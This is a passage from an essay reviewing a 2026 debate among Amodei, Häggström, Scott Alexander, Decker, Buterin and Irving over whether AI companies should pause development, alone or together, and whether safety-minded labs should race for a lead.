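### A general pause

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Häggström replies that a company on track to destroy the world should stop even if its competitors do not. If Häggström is right about the danger, the few months a company might lose to its rivals hardly matter.

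Much of the disagreement is about who would stop. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Scott Alexander says his first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about safety. But he opposes a campaign focused on getting each company to stop alone. Decker (2026) agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety*, arguing that trailing companies would catch up and everyone would then take more risks. An AI company sponsored Decker's post, though he says his views are independent.

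In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects to the fallback plan Alexander defends, in which safety-minded companies race ahead and use their lead for safety work. He thinks this is much the same as racing for national dominance, since both plans assume that the right people should build dangerous AI first. Each company can indeed use this reasoning to justify speeding up, and together they leave less time for safety work. The argument for keeping a lead is stronger if a company commits in advance to using it for safety.

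The case for a long general pause depends on more of the catastrophe argument being true than the case for testing does. A pause would also delay evidence about more capable systems, though researchers could use the time to study existing ones. The case for a pause would be stronger if outside tests showed that failures became more serious as models improved and that safeguards did not keep up.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a version that gives up less. One leading company would stop training more capable models and move its staff to alignment and products, then resume if the others did not follow. Irving concedes that companies find it hard to act on ambiguous evidence about what their competitors are doing. A fixed deadline would help. At worst the company would lose part of a short lead. It would also learn whether its competitors are willing to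 stop, which Decker and his opponents can now only guess.
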